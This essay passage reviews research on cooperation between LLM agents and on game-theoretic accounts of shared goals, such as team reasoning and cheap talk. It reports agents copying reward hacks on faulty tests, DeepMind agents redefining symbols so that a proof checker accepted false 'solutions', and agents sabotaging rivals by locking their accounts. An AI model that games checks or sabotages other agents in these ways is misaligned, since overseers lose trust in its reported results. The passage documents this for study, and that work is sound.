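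For the other seven models, spelling out the steps helped more than the bonus did. GPT-5 mini, one of the supposedly unwilling models, doubled its output with no change in its payoffs. An agent told to maximise the system's revenue has to work out how, and some agents seem to have settled on trading. Telling them to send what others ask for rules that out. Hiding revenues helped most of the weaker models, perhaps by making the work look less like a contest, but Sonnet 4 did worse when revenues were hidden.

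Developers can also build the incentive into training. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), models practised on a table of ratings that each agent could see only part of. They earned rewards for giving or requesting information that helped a teammate reach the right answer. After training, the models shared more private information and made better use of what teammates told them.

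### Newer models share unasked, but often pool badly

The strongest models of late 2026 sometimes share information without being told to. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test each function at only eight points and then had to predict the function's values at other points. The only goal named in the instructions was the agent's own average score. The instructions mentioned a message board, but not who else might read it.

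Five agents that pooled their observations could have up to 40 test points for each function instead of eight. GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, Google's Argon 4 about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. Argon 4's average score rose the most, from 0.63 without the message board to 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) posted nothing. Nobody had told them that other agents were working on the same functions, so their silence doesn't show that they were unwilling to help.

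Agents may also have posted out of self-interest. An agent that shares its observations may get others' in return, and copies of the same model are likely to respond alike. The agents that Eichhorn and colleagues studied in more detail posted more when they had more functions in common, and least when they could make the most observations of their own. Agents interested only in their own scores would follow the same pattern.

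Agents that agree on a goal and are free to share information can still choose the wrong option as a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members decisively favoured the right one. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other Claude models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance. No agent had a private payoff to protect, but agents either didn't mention their own facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed.

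*CollabSim* (2026) reports the same failure in a similar task, even when the prompts explained theories of good collaboration. The agents sometimes treated these theories as advice to be polite and agreed too early. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguish three requirements: the messages must contain enough information, the sender must pick out the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it. They found that even when the messages contain enough information, the sender can fail to pick out the relevant evidence or the recipient can fail to use it. Rewarding agents for sending messages would do little to fix the recipient's failure.

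### When the private choice pays

In a public goods game, unlike in case E, an agent has a private reason to ignore the shared goal. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, free-ride more than other models. OpenAI's o1-mini gave about 5 of its 20 tokens on average, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave about 19. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been giving around 10 and concluded that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

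That reasoning is correct for a selfish agent, so the failure did not come from a lack of competence. But both models date from 2024 and differ in many ways besides reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared information best in case E. Reasoning may help an agent find the selfish choice when there is one, without making the agent selfish in general.

Instructions can also move agents against their private interest. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small open models used energy for every word they generated and gained it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out shut down until another donated energy to it. The prompt told each agent to maximise either its own energy or the total energy of all the agents. The group instruction led agents to donate energy to revive others, and some donors then ran out and shut down. The models had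 only 4 to 9 billion parameters, so this kind of sacrifice doesn't require strategic sophistication.

Larger models don't reliably protect a shared resource. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in teams of five copies that could not talk to one another. In a version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as teams gained experience. In a second game, apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, and every team eventually stripped the orchard. Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. It understood the dilemma, which its notes discussed explicitly, but it still exhausted the resource or was exploited.

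In a team of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, though this left it worse off. No single agent could save the orchard, because the others could eat whatever it left. Guo and colleagues ran only three versions of each game per model, so small differences between models mean little.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. That could help in a stag hunt, but it does harm when they all compete for the same resource. Anthropic reports that when agents had to share a job queue and couldn't otherwise coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the queue accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected together, even though they could talk.

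Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Like the thermostat, the program could be in only one state, so no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by locking their accounts. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. The instructions named only private goals, and the agents that agreed a truce reached a shared goal by talking to each other.

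### Hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies in advance instead of choosing every move, so that studying large populations would take less computation. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write collective or selfish strategies and then turn each into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

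The instruction had a large effect, but the size of the effect varied between models. When tested against every possible sequence of moves by three partners in a public goods game, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT contributed 68 and 67 per cent of the time, and those from Gemini 39 per cent. The typical Gemini strategy was close to contributing only if all three partners had done so in the previous round, while for the other two models one partner was enough. An instruction to serve the group therefore doesn't determine how much cooperation an agent requires from others before it contributes.

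Agents that pursued the shared goal didn't always reach it. In one game, each agent gets a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and also keeps 1 if it doesn't contribute. The group's total is highest when exactly half contribute. If all 64 members of a group contribute, they meet the threshold but waste 32 contributions, and their total is about three-quarters of the way from the worst possible to the best. Groups made up entirely of collective strategies tended to contribute too much in this way, because they had no way to decide who should stand aside.

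Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. Users occasionally compared results with someone else and tended to copy whoever earned more. The table shows the final state of the population, with total payoffs on a scale from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best possible (100 per cent).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
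|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold for a group benefit | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, chance sometimes puts several collective assistants together, and others imitate their success. This rarely happens in a group of 64. In the public goods game, the giver's return on a contribution of 1 also falls from 0.50 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of a stronger temptation not to contribute.

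The assistants in this simulation broadly did what their users told them to. The users abandoned the shared goal because selfish instructions earned them more. Making agents more obedient would not solve that problem, since the choice of instruction is itself a social dilemma.

### Assigned identities

Many multi-agent systems give each agent a role to play, and the role can affect the agent's choices more than the payoffs do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents act as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, pollution and inaction formed an equilibrium under the payoffs, but joint environmental action did not. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the full payoff table.

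Agents given role descriptions almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. When agents could see the payoffs but had no role descriptions, Qwen2.5 7B reached it in 65 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5 32B in 90 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never reached it under any condition.

Even without roles, the Qwen models did not consistently maximise their payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, joint environmental action was the equilibrium. Qwen2.5 32B reached it 96 per cent of the time with neither roles nor visible payoffs, but only 17 per cent of the time when it could see the payoffs. An agent that followed its payoffs would have done well in both kinds of scenario. The payoff table had 16 rows of four numbers, so the models may have misread it, or seeing it may have prompted them to act competitively. All four models are small and date from 2024 or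 earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Telling an agent how similar its partner is can also change whether it cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports tests of this on models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In the stag hunt, the models mostly chose the shared option when told nothing about similarity. Claude chose it less often when told that the similarity was below 80 per cent, but still at least half the time. In a public goods game, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60 per cent.

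### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn from one another to ignore an instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, and passing earned it only a label marking its work as accepted.

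Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams whose members could see each other's previous work, 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Several other OpenAI models and two small open ones also copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This difference may not apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in general, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

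A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by signalling that cheating is permitted or by showing how to do it, and Vaid found evidence for both. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was the same. So permission matters, but most agents still copied a method they had seen penalised. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

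The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but much less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also placed a single persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Not all of this was copying, since in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.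 On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

Something similar happened at Google DeepMind without any planted cheat, when 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to turn an unproved conjecture into a trivial statement. The automatic checker accepted the result because it compared only the literal text of each theorem, which the trick didn't change, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the trick spread through a library of accepted proofs and then through messages between agents, some of which were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Within 85 minutes of the start, the group had "solved" every remaining problem.

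Some of the DeepMind agents protested, but they had no way to stop the spread. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of a protest depended on its timing. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it had already been marked as accepted.

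## Can an agent adopt the shared goal when nothing rewards it?

A designer can give a language model the shared goal as an instruction, or give a learning agent a weight on its partner's reward. In both cases, the agent's concern for the shared goal comes from the designer. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose simulation supplied the idea of private and shared peaks, make the stronger claim that alignment between their agents arose from the agents' own interaction, without any outside incentive.

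### Two agents on a ring

The simulation places two agents, A and B, on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has a private target cell, and the two share a third target. In one layout, the shared target is cell 30, A's private target is cell 15 and B's is cell 45. An agent is equally satisfied at either its private target or the shared one, whether or not the other agent is there.

The task is hard because neither agent knows where it is on the ring. At every step, each agent's sensor reads yes or no, and a yes is more likely near a food source. At best, A's sensor detects a source 99 per cent of the time and B's only 5 per cent. Suppose each agent thinks it is equally likely to be at the source or in a distant cell where the sensor almost never reads yes. After one no, A can lower its estimate of being at the source from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but B can lower its estimate only to 49 per cent.

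Each agent's belief about its position is a set of probabilities, one for each cell. Its desire is a second set, describing where it wants to be, with a peak at each of its two targets. At every step it can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put, and it picks the option that would bring its belief closest to its desire. It then revises its belief to fit the latest sensor reading. Choosing a move and revising the belief both reduce free energy, which here measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The agent tries to minimize free energy rather than maximize a payoff. This approach, called active inference, began as a theory of how brains perceive and act.

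In two of the four versions of the simulation, B also draws conclusions from A's movements, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. B can see how far away A is and how A last moved, and it knows which cells A wants to reach. An agent that stands still is probably at a target. If A stands still five cells behind B, A is probably at cell 15 or 30, so B is probably at cell 20 or 35.

The other ability is goal alignment. The goal-alignment weight γ determines how far an agent discounts its private goal:

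desire = shared part + (1 − γ) × private part.

When γ is 0, the private and shared targets both count fully, and when γ is 1, only the shared target counts. Each agent also assumes that the same rule applies to its partner. In the example, B can then rule out cell 15 as A's position, so B knows that A is at 30 and that B is at 35.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran each version 180 times, with starting positions spread evenly around the ring.

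| Model | B infers from A's movements | γ | Targets pursued | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | Shared and private about equally | A did well, B badly |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | Shared and private about equally | B improved, the group did not |
| 3 | No | 1 | Mainly shared | The group improved, but B was slower than in model 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | Mainly shared | Best for B and for the group |

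In the first two models, if the agents' choices were independent, both reached the shared target in only about a quarter of runs. The group's score depended on reaching that target, so B's better sense of direction in model 2 did little for the group. Alignment alone gave both agents the same destination, but B still struggled to find it. The two abilities worked best together because B could learn more from A's movements when A had only one place to go.

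### Did the alignment emerge?

B succeeded in model 4 through interaction, since nobody told it where it was and it worked this out partly by watching A. But the agents did not come to prefer the shared goal through interaction. Kaufmann and colleagues set γ to 0 or 1 before each run, and nothing during the run could change it. They also told the agents which targets were shared. With γ at 1, an agent has no preference for the private target, so if it succeeds in reaching a target, that target must be the shared one.

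The agents also gave up very little. An agent is equally satisfied at either target whatever its partner does, so R, S, T and P are all equal. Greed and fear are both zero, as in case E, so the simulation leaves out both the temptation that keeps agents apart in case C and the doubt that keeps them apart in case A.

Dropping the private target puts an agent at a small disadvantage because it has further to travel. On a ring with this layout, a randomly chosen cell is on average 9.4 cells from the nearer of A's two targets but 15 cells from the shared one. B benefits when A aligns because A's movements become easier to interpret, but A gains nothing when B aligns because it ignores B's movements. If each agent could set its own γ, B would benefit if A chose a high value, but A would have no reason to do so.

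A higher private peak would make alignment more costly. Kaufmann and colleagues did not try unequal peaks, but a calculation that is not in their paper shows what their rule implies. Treat each desire as a bump above a flat floor, and let the private bump be h times as high as the shared one. The rule shrinks the private bump to (1 − γ)h and leaves the shared bump at 1. The shared goal is therefore the stronger desire only if

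γ > 1 − 1/h.

If the private and shared peaks are equally high, any γ above 0 is enough. The threshold rises to 0.33 if the private peak is one and a half times as high as the shared one, to 0.5 if it is twice as high, and to 0.9 if it is ten times as high. Exceeding the threshold may still not be enough for agents that look only one step ahead, because an agent that reaches its private target first could stop there as long as any bump remains. Only γ = 1 removes the bump altogether, and that was the only value above 0 that Kaufmann and colleagues used.

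We can apply the same rule to the two-site examples by multiplying T and P by 1 − γ, so that the agent acts as if its private site were worth less. In case A, this lowers the threshold to 0.6 × (1 − γ), just as a prosocial weight of the same size does. In case C, a γ above 1/6 brings T below 10 and turns the game into a stag hunt. At γ = 0.5, an agent in case C goes to the shared site if it thinks its partner is at least 43 per cent likely to come. In both cases, going to the shared site remains a gamble on the partner unless γ is 1.

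Goal alignment can also do harm. In case D, where two agents earn 12 each by staying private and 10 each by meeting, a γ of 0.5 makes each agent treat its private site as if it were worth 6. The agents then face the same choice as in case A, and if they trust each other, they meet and each earn 2 less than they would by staying private. The rule favours whichever goal is labelled "shared", even when another goal would be better for the group. This problem could not arise in the simulation, because the shared target was also the group's optimum.

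Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the rule may seem "quite artificial", since it requires each agent to take a leap of faith about its partner, and they say they assigned the shared goals from outside for simplicity. They hope that in a larger model γ could change through learning or selection, and they expect it would then settle above zero.

Selection could raise γ if pairs with a high γ survived and other pairs died out. This would still reward alignment, but over a longer period than an agent's lifetime. The result also depends on whether selection acts on pairs or individuals. In case C, selection among pairs would favour two aligned agents, which earn 20 between them, over two unaligned ones, which earn 12, but selection among individuals would favour an unaligned agent with an aligned partner, because the unaligned agent earns 12 by itself.

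In a later talk with colleagues, Rafael Kaufmann called the modelling "pretty outdated" and the paper exploratory, but thought the results still held. They do hold as results about how two agents find a target that someone else chose for them.

### Predicting a partner without sharing its goal

Later simulations with active inference help separate understanding a partner from caring what happens to it. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) put two agents in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and gave each the other's corner as its goal. The shortest route for both runs through the central cell, and agents that enter the same cell get stuck there permanently. Without theory of mind, both agents headed for the centre and got stuck. When one of them could model the other's beliefs and goals, it foresaw the collision and went round the edge, and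 both reached their goals.

In a second task, both agents knew of the same apple, which only one of them could eat. The agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other and found one elsewhere. It did not adopt its partner's goal in either task. It served its own goal better by predicting what its partner would do, and the partner benefited as a by-product. This works when the two goals are compatible, but in case C accurate prediction helps no more than trust does.

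Pitliya and colleagues criticise earlier models for assuming that agents have identical goals. One of those models comes from *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), in which two agents in a small maze have to press the same button, red or blue. Each infers from the other's movements which button it is heading for. If only one agent knows the right colour, it may take a five-move route round the edge instead of a three-move route through the middle, because the longer route shows its partner earlier where it is heading. The leader can't succeed unless its partner presses the same button, so the extra moves serve its own goal and aren't a sacrifice for the pair.

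The flocking model in *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) goes further and gives the agents no explicit idea of a joint goal. Its 100 simulated birds infer their own headings from their neighbours' and gradually line up. The flock as a whole then carries information about a predator's position that not every bird has. Coordination emerges from local interaction, but all the birds have identical internal models, and none has a destination of its own to give up.

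*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction and concern separately in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. An agent weights its partner's expected payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ. During the game, some agents also update their estimates of how cooperative, responsive and caring their partner is.

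When both agents had λ = 0 and did not learn about each other, they defected in every round. When they did learn about each other, they still almost never cooperated at the same time. When they learned in the same way but had λ = 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

The payoffs explain why the weight λ mattered so much. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator earns 3 instead of 5, so it loses 2 while its partner gains 3. Cooperating is worthwhile if 3λ is more than 2(1 − λ), so λ must be above 0.4. In the simulations where both agents had the same weight and could learn, mutual cooperation passed 50 per cent at about that value. Learning helped most when an agent was close to the threshold. For an agent with λ = 0.4 and a partner with a higher weight, learning raised mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent.

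Looking ahead greatly increased cooperation in one setting, where agents with λ = 0.3 played against tit for tat. Agents that considered only the current round cooperated 47 per cent of the time, while those that looked one round further ahead cooperated 95 per cent of the time. The second group also earned more, because cooperating now led tit for tat to cooperate in the next round. The partner's response therefore rewarded cooperation, and looking ahead let agents take that reward into account.

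Albarracin and colleagues also set λ from outside, so an agent couldn't change it. When an agent with λ = 0.6 played a partner with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned almost 5 points less per round. The agent could learn that its partner was exploiting it, but its λ stayed the same.

### Hi-Lo

Even if every agent cares about the group, that may not be enough for them to adopt the shared goal. Suppose the two agents in case A each want only to maximise the pair's average payoff. Each then needs to be only 30 per cent sure that the other will adopt the shared goal before adopting it too, as with prosocial learners that count both rewards equally. But if each expects the other to keep its private goal, both will keep their own.

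Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, make the same argument about a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. If each player cares only about the average, the mixed outcome is worth 5 to both. Defecting is no longer dominant, but it is still the best reply to a defector. Caring about the average therefore removes the players' conflict but leaves them with a coordination problem.

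The simplest form of this problem is called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose high or low. They get a good payoff if both choose high, a smaller one if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. *Approaching Collectivity Collectively* retells Robert Sugden's example of two footballers, one about to pass and the other running to receive the ball. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently.

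Both should obviously choose the right, but standard game theory can't derive this from the players' rationality. As in the stag hunt, each player's best choice depends on what the other expects, and nothing in the theory settles those expectations. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select the right, but theorists have to add these criteria because they don't follow from the assumption that players maximise their payoffs.

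Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, cites a Hi-Lo experiment in which 54 of 56 people chose high. A theory of rational choice seems incomplete if it can't recommend what almost everyone does in a game where nobody has anything to gain by doing otherwise.

### From "what should I do?" to "what should we do?"

Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately proposed that the missing piece is the question players ask. Standard theory has each player ask "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what the other player will do. In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of choices for the group, and does their own part of it. Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with premises:

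1. I am a member of the group.
2. Everyone in the group thinks of it as a single agent, and everyone knows this.
3. Everyone wants the group's payoff to be as large as possible, and everyone knows this.
4. One combination of choices gives the group its largest payoff, and everyone knows which.

The conclusion is that I should do my part of that combination. "Everyone knows" has to mean common knowledge, which means that each member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose high, so each player chooses high. Neither player needs to predict the other's choice first, because the argument determines both choices together.

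*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies the same reasoning to the stag hunt. In case A, two team reasoners who meet the four conditions both go to the shared site for any private peak below 10. In case C they also both go, because that gives the largest total, 20, even though each could earn 12 by staying private while the other goes. In case E, where an individual has no reason to choose either way, they both help.

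Team reasoners follow whatever combination of choices is best for the group, so in case D they stay at their private sites, where they earn 24 between them. An agent with γ = 1 would go to the shared site and be worse off, because γ ties it to a particular goal.

Bacharach distinguished a team reasoner from a team benefactor. As *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* explains, a benefactor wants what is good for the team but still decides as an individual, while a team reasoner also looks at the problem from the team's point of view. The caring agents of Albarracin and colleagues are benefactors in this sense. The agents in case A who want only to maximise the pair's average are also benefactors, and they still might not meet.

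Team reasoners also need to agree on what counts as best for the team. Suppose T in case C rises from 12 to 25. The largest total is now 25, reached when one agent goes to the shared site and earns nothing while the other stays private. A team that maximises its total would ask one member to make that sacrifice, assuming it could settle which one. Gold contrasts this with Sugden's later view that team reasoning aims at mutual benefit, which requires each member to get more than they could guarantee themselves alone. An agent in case C can guarantee itself 6 by staying private, so meeting at the shared site, where both get 10, satisfies Sugden's requirement and the sacrifice does not.

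### When the partner may not be thinking as a team

The argument assumes that everyone thinks as a member of the team, which is often doubtful. Bacharach therefore proposed a version in which each player thinks this way only with some probability, ω. A team reasoner looks for the plan that works best for the group, given that only team reasoners will follow it.

Suppose that in case A anyone who isn't a team reasoner stays private. If the team reasoners go shared, both agents go with probability ω², exactly one goes with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither goes with probability (1 − ω)². The pair's average payoffs are then 10, 3 and 6, so going is better for the pair than staying private if

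10ω² + 3 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² > 6.

This holds when ω is above 0.6, which is also the level of belief a selfish agent needs. So two players who adopt the group's point of view can still have good reason to stay private in case A if they doubt that others share it.

In case C, a lone attempt at the shared goal doesn't reduce the pair's total, and there is always some chance that the partner will attempt it too. Under the cautious version, a team reasoner should therefore attempt it even if ω is 0.01, when it will almost certainly earn 0 while its partner earns 12.

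Sugden avoids this result by requiring assurance. On his account, a team member is ready to do their part but acts only if they have reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. The requirement protects team members from exploitation, but it makes the shared choice depend again on what each member expects of the others.

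### What makes an agent think as "we"?

The main objection to team reasoning is that it explains what agents do once they think as a team but not why they start. Bacharach and Sugden answer it differently, and neither shows that a self-interested agent has a reason to start thinking as a team.

Bacharach argues that whether a person adopts the shared goal depends on their frame, the set of concepts they use to think about a situation. People don't choose their frame. Features of the situation bring it to mind, much as someone may see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. A game that offers both players something better than a poor equilibrium tends to make them think as "we". In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may also notice that their partner could double-cross them, which makes them less likely to think this way. Bacharach's account fits the roughly even split between cooperation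 and defection in experiments, but it doesn't predict which people will cooperate.

Sugden leaves more room for choice. People may come to think as a team because they have made public commitments or have seen others cooperate before, and they can then decide whether to accept team reasoning. But as Gold explains, neither Sugden nor Bacharach thinks this decision can be rational in the usual sense of being the best means to an end. Every end belongs either to an individual or to a team, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between individual and team reasoning.

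Susan Hurley argued that an individual can join a group because they see that it would bring about results they prefer. But in case C, an individual does even better if their partner joins and they don't. *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that Hurley fails to show that people must become team members to get the advantages of coordinating in Hi-Lo. According to Gold, the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and David Gauthier also believe that thinking or cooperating in this way is rational, but both admit that they lack an argument for it.

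Some economists and psychologists object that the theory abandons the principle that people choose what is best by their own preferences. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* raises this objection and tests an alternative that keeps the principle. In that alternative, each player acts as if the partner will foresee their choice and make the best reply to it. A player in Hi-Lo who chooses high can then expect the partner to choose high too. The same reasoning leads to the shared site in case A, where the best reply to choosing the shared site is to choose it too, and to the private site in case C.

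Experiments have not settled whether people reason as teams. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* says that theories of team reasoning have empirical support, but Gold describes the results of four experiments comparing team reasoning with a rival theory as mixed and hard to explain in a unified way. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test because people who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and to expect more cooperation from them, and either could explain why they cooperate. Hi-Lo avoids this problem, but nearly everyone already chooses high, which leaves little room to detect an effect. Researchers have therefore made the game harder by adding options, giving the players unequal payoffs or drawing attention to the low choice.

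The rival theory in those four experiments assumes that people reason only a step or two ahead. In one version, the simplest players choose at random, and slightly more sophisticated players choose the best reply to them. In Hi-Lo, the more sophisticated players also choose high, because it has a higher expected payoff against a random partner. In case A, they choose the private site, because that choice is risk dominant. A stag hunt of this kind therefore distinguishes the two theories better than Hi-Lo does.

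Results from the stag hunt experiments do not fit simple team reasoning well. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, team reasoners who trusted each other should have chosen the shared option in every game, but in some games few players were choosing it by the end. Many players in those games either weren't thinking as a team or didn't trust their partners to, and being paired with a series of strangers does little to encourage team thinking.

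People may adopt the shared goal more readily when they can talk. In notes that Gold and Sugden quote, Bacharach gives the example of someone asking, "Would you like to dance?" The question doesn't change what either person gains from dancing, but it can prompt the other person to see dancing as something the two of them could do together.

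## Can signals and promises bring agents to the shared goal?

Agents that can talk before they choose can reduce strategic uncertainty by telling each other where they are going. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff, it binds no one and it can't be verified. Like any signal, it can work only by changing what the listener expects.

Signals and promises may not work at all. If a listener ignores every message, the speaker might as well send random ones, and if the messages are random, the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this a babbling equilibrium and point out that one always exists. But they think it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language, because such people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

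### When is "I will go to the shared site" believable?

Farrell and Rabin give a listener two tests for judging a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker does best to carry it out once the partner believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the partner to believe it only when it is true. A promise to go to the shared site passes the first test only if R is above T. It fails the second if T is above P, because a speaker who plans to stay private then gains by luring its partner there.

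| Case | Gain from keeping the promise if the partner believes it (R − T) | Gain from luring the partner and staying private (T − P) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 6 |
| D | −2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 4 |

An agent that plans to go to its private site has no motive to lie in case A but gains 2 by lying in case B. In cases C and D the promise isn't worth keeping, and even a true promise would be useless because staying private is the listener's dominant choice too. In case E the speaker always wants its partner to believe the promise but has no reason to keep or break it.

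Theorists disagree about Case B. Joseph Farrell's argument starts with a speaker who has not yet decided what to do. If the speaker says "shared" and thinks its partner believes the message, it expects 10 from going and 8 from staying, so it goes. The partner can work this out and therefore has reason to believe the message.

Robert Aumann's 1990 argument starts with a speaker who distrusts its partner and has already decided to pursue its private goal. That speaker also says "shared", because it gains 2 if the partner chooses the shared goal. Trusting and distrustful speakers therefore send the same message, which *Signaling Games* (2007) calls pooling, and the partner learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to play the better equilibrium is not self-enforcing in such a game. His argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had earlier ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance,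 to drop payoff dominance as a criterion.

Both arguments are consistent, but they differ in how many speakers would lie. Suppose the listener thinks that half of all speakers have decided to go to the shared site, and that a fraction h of the others would admit that they are staying private. After the listener hears "shared", the probability it assigns to the speaker telling the truth should be 1/(2 − h). If nobody admits to staying private, the probability stays at 1/2, as Aumann says. The listener in case B needs a probability of 0.75, so the promise persuades it only if at least two-thirds of those staying private are honest. In case A it needs 0.6, so one-third is enough. A speaker in case A also loses nothing by being honest, so the promise should work better there for two reasons.

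Farrell conceded that Aumann's argument is compelling if agents choose their move before their message, but he thought matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first. Farrell and Rabin later acknowledged the argument's force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to get two hunters to hunt the stag together.

### Messages about facts

An agent may also know something that its partner doesn't, such as where the shared site is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much of this knowledge cheap talk can convey, and Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) summarises the result. The informed agent can reveal everything if the two agents' interests are identical, and nothing if they are directly opposed. When their interests partly overlap, it can be truthful only by being vague, and it can credibly say fewer distinct things as those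 interests diverge.

Suppose the best meeting place is equally likely to be anywhere along a road one kilometre long, and only one agent knows where it is. Its partner wants to go there, but the informed agent wants the partner to stop 100 metres further on. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between where the partner stops and where that agent wants it to stop. Exact directions fail because the informed agent would add 100 metres to them. The partner would learn to subtract 100 metres, and the informed agent would then add 200.

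Two vague messages do work, "in the first 300 metres" and "beyond 300 metres". The partner goes to the middle of the stretch named, at 150 or 650 metres. If the place is at exactly 300 metres, the informed agent would like its partner at 400, which is halfway between those two points, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. If the place is nearer or further than 300 metres, it prefers the true message. Any exaggeration would now have to be far larger than the agent wants.

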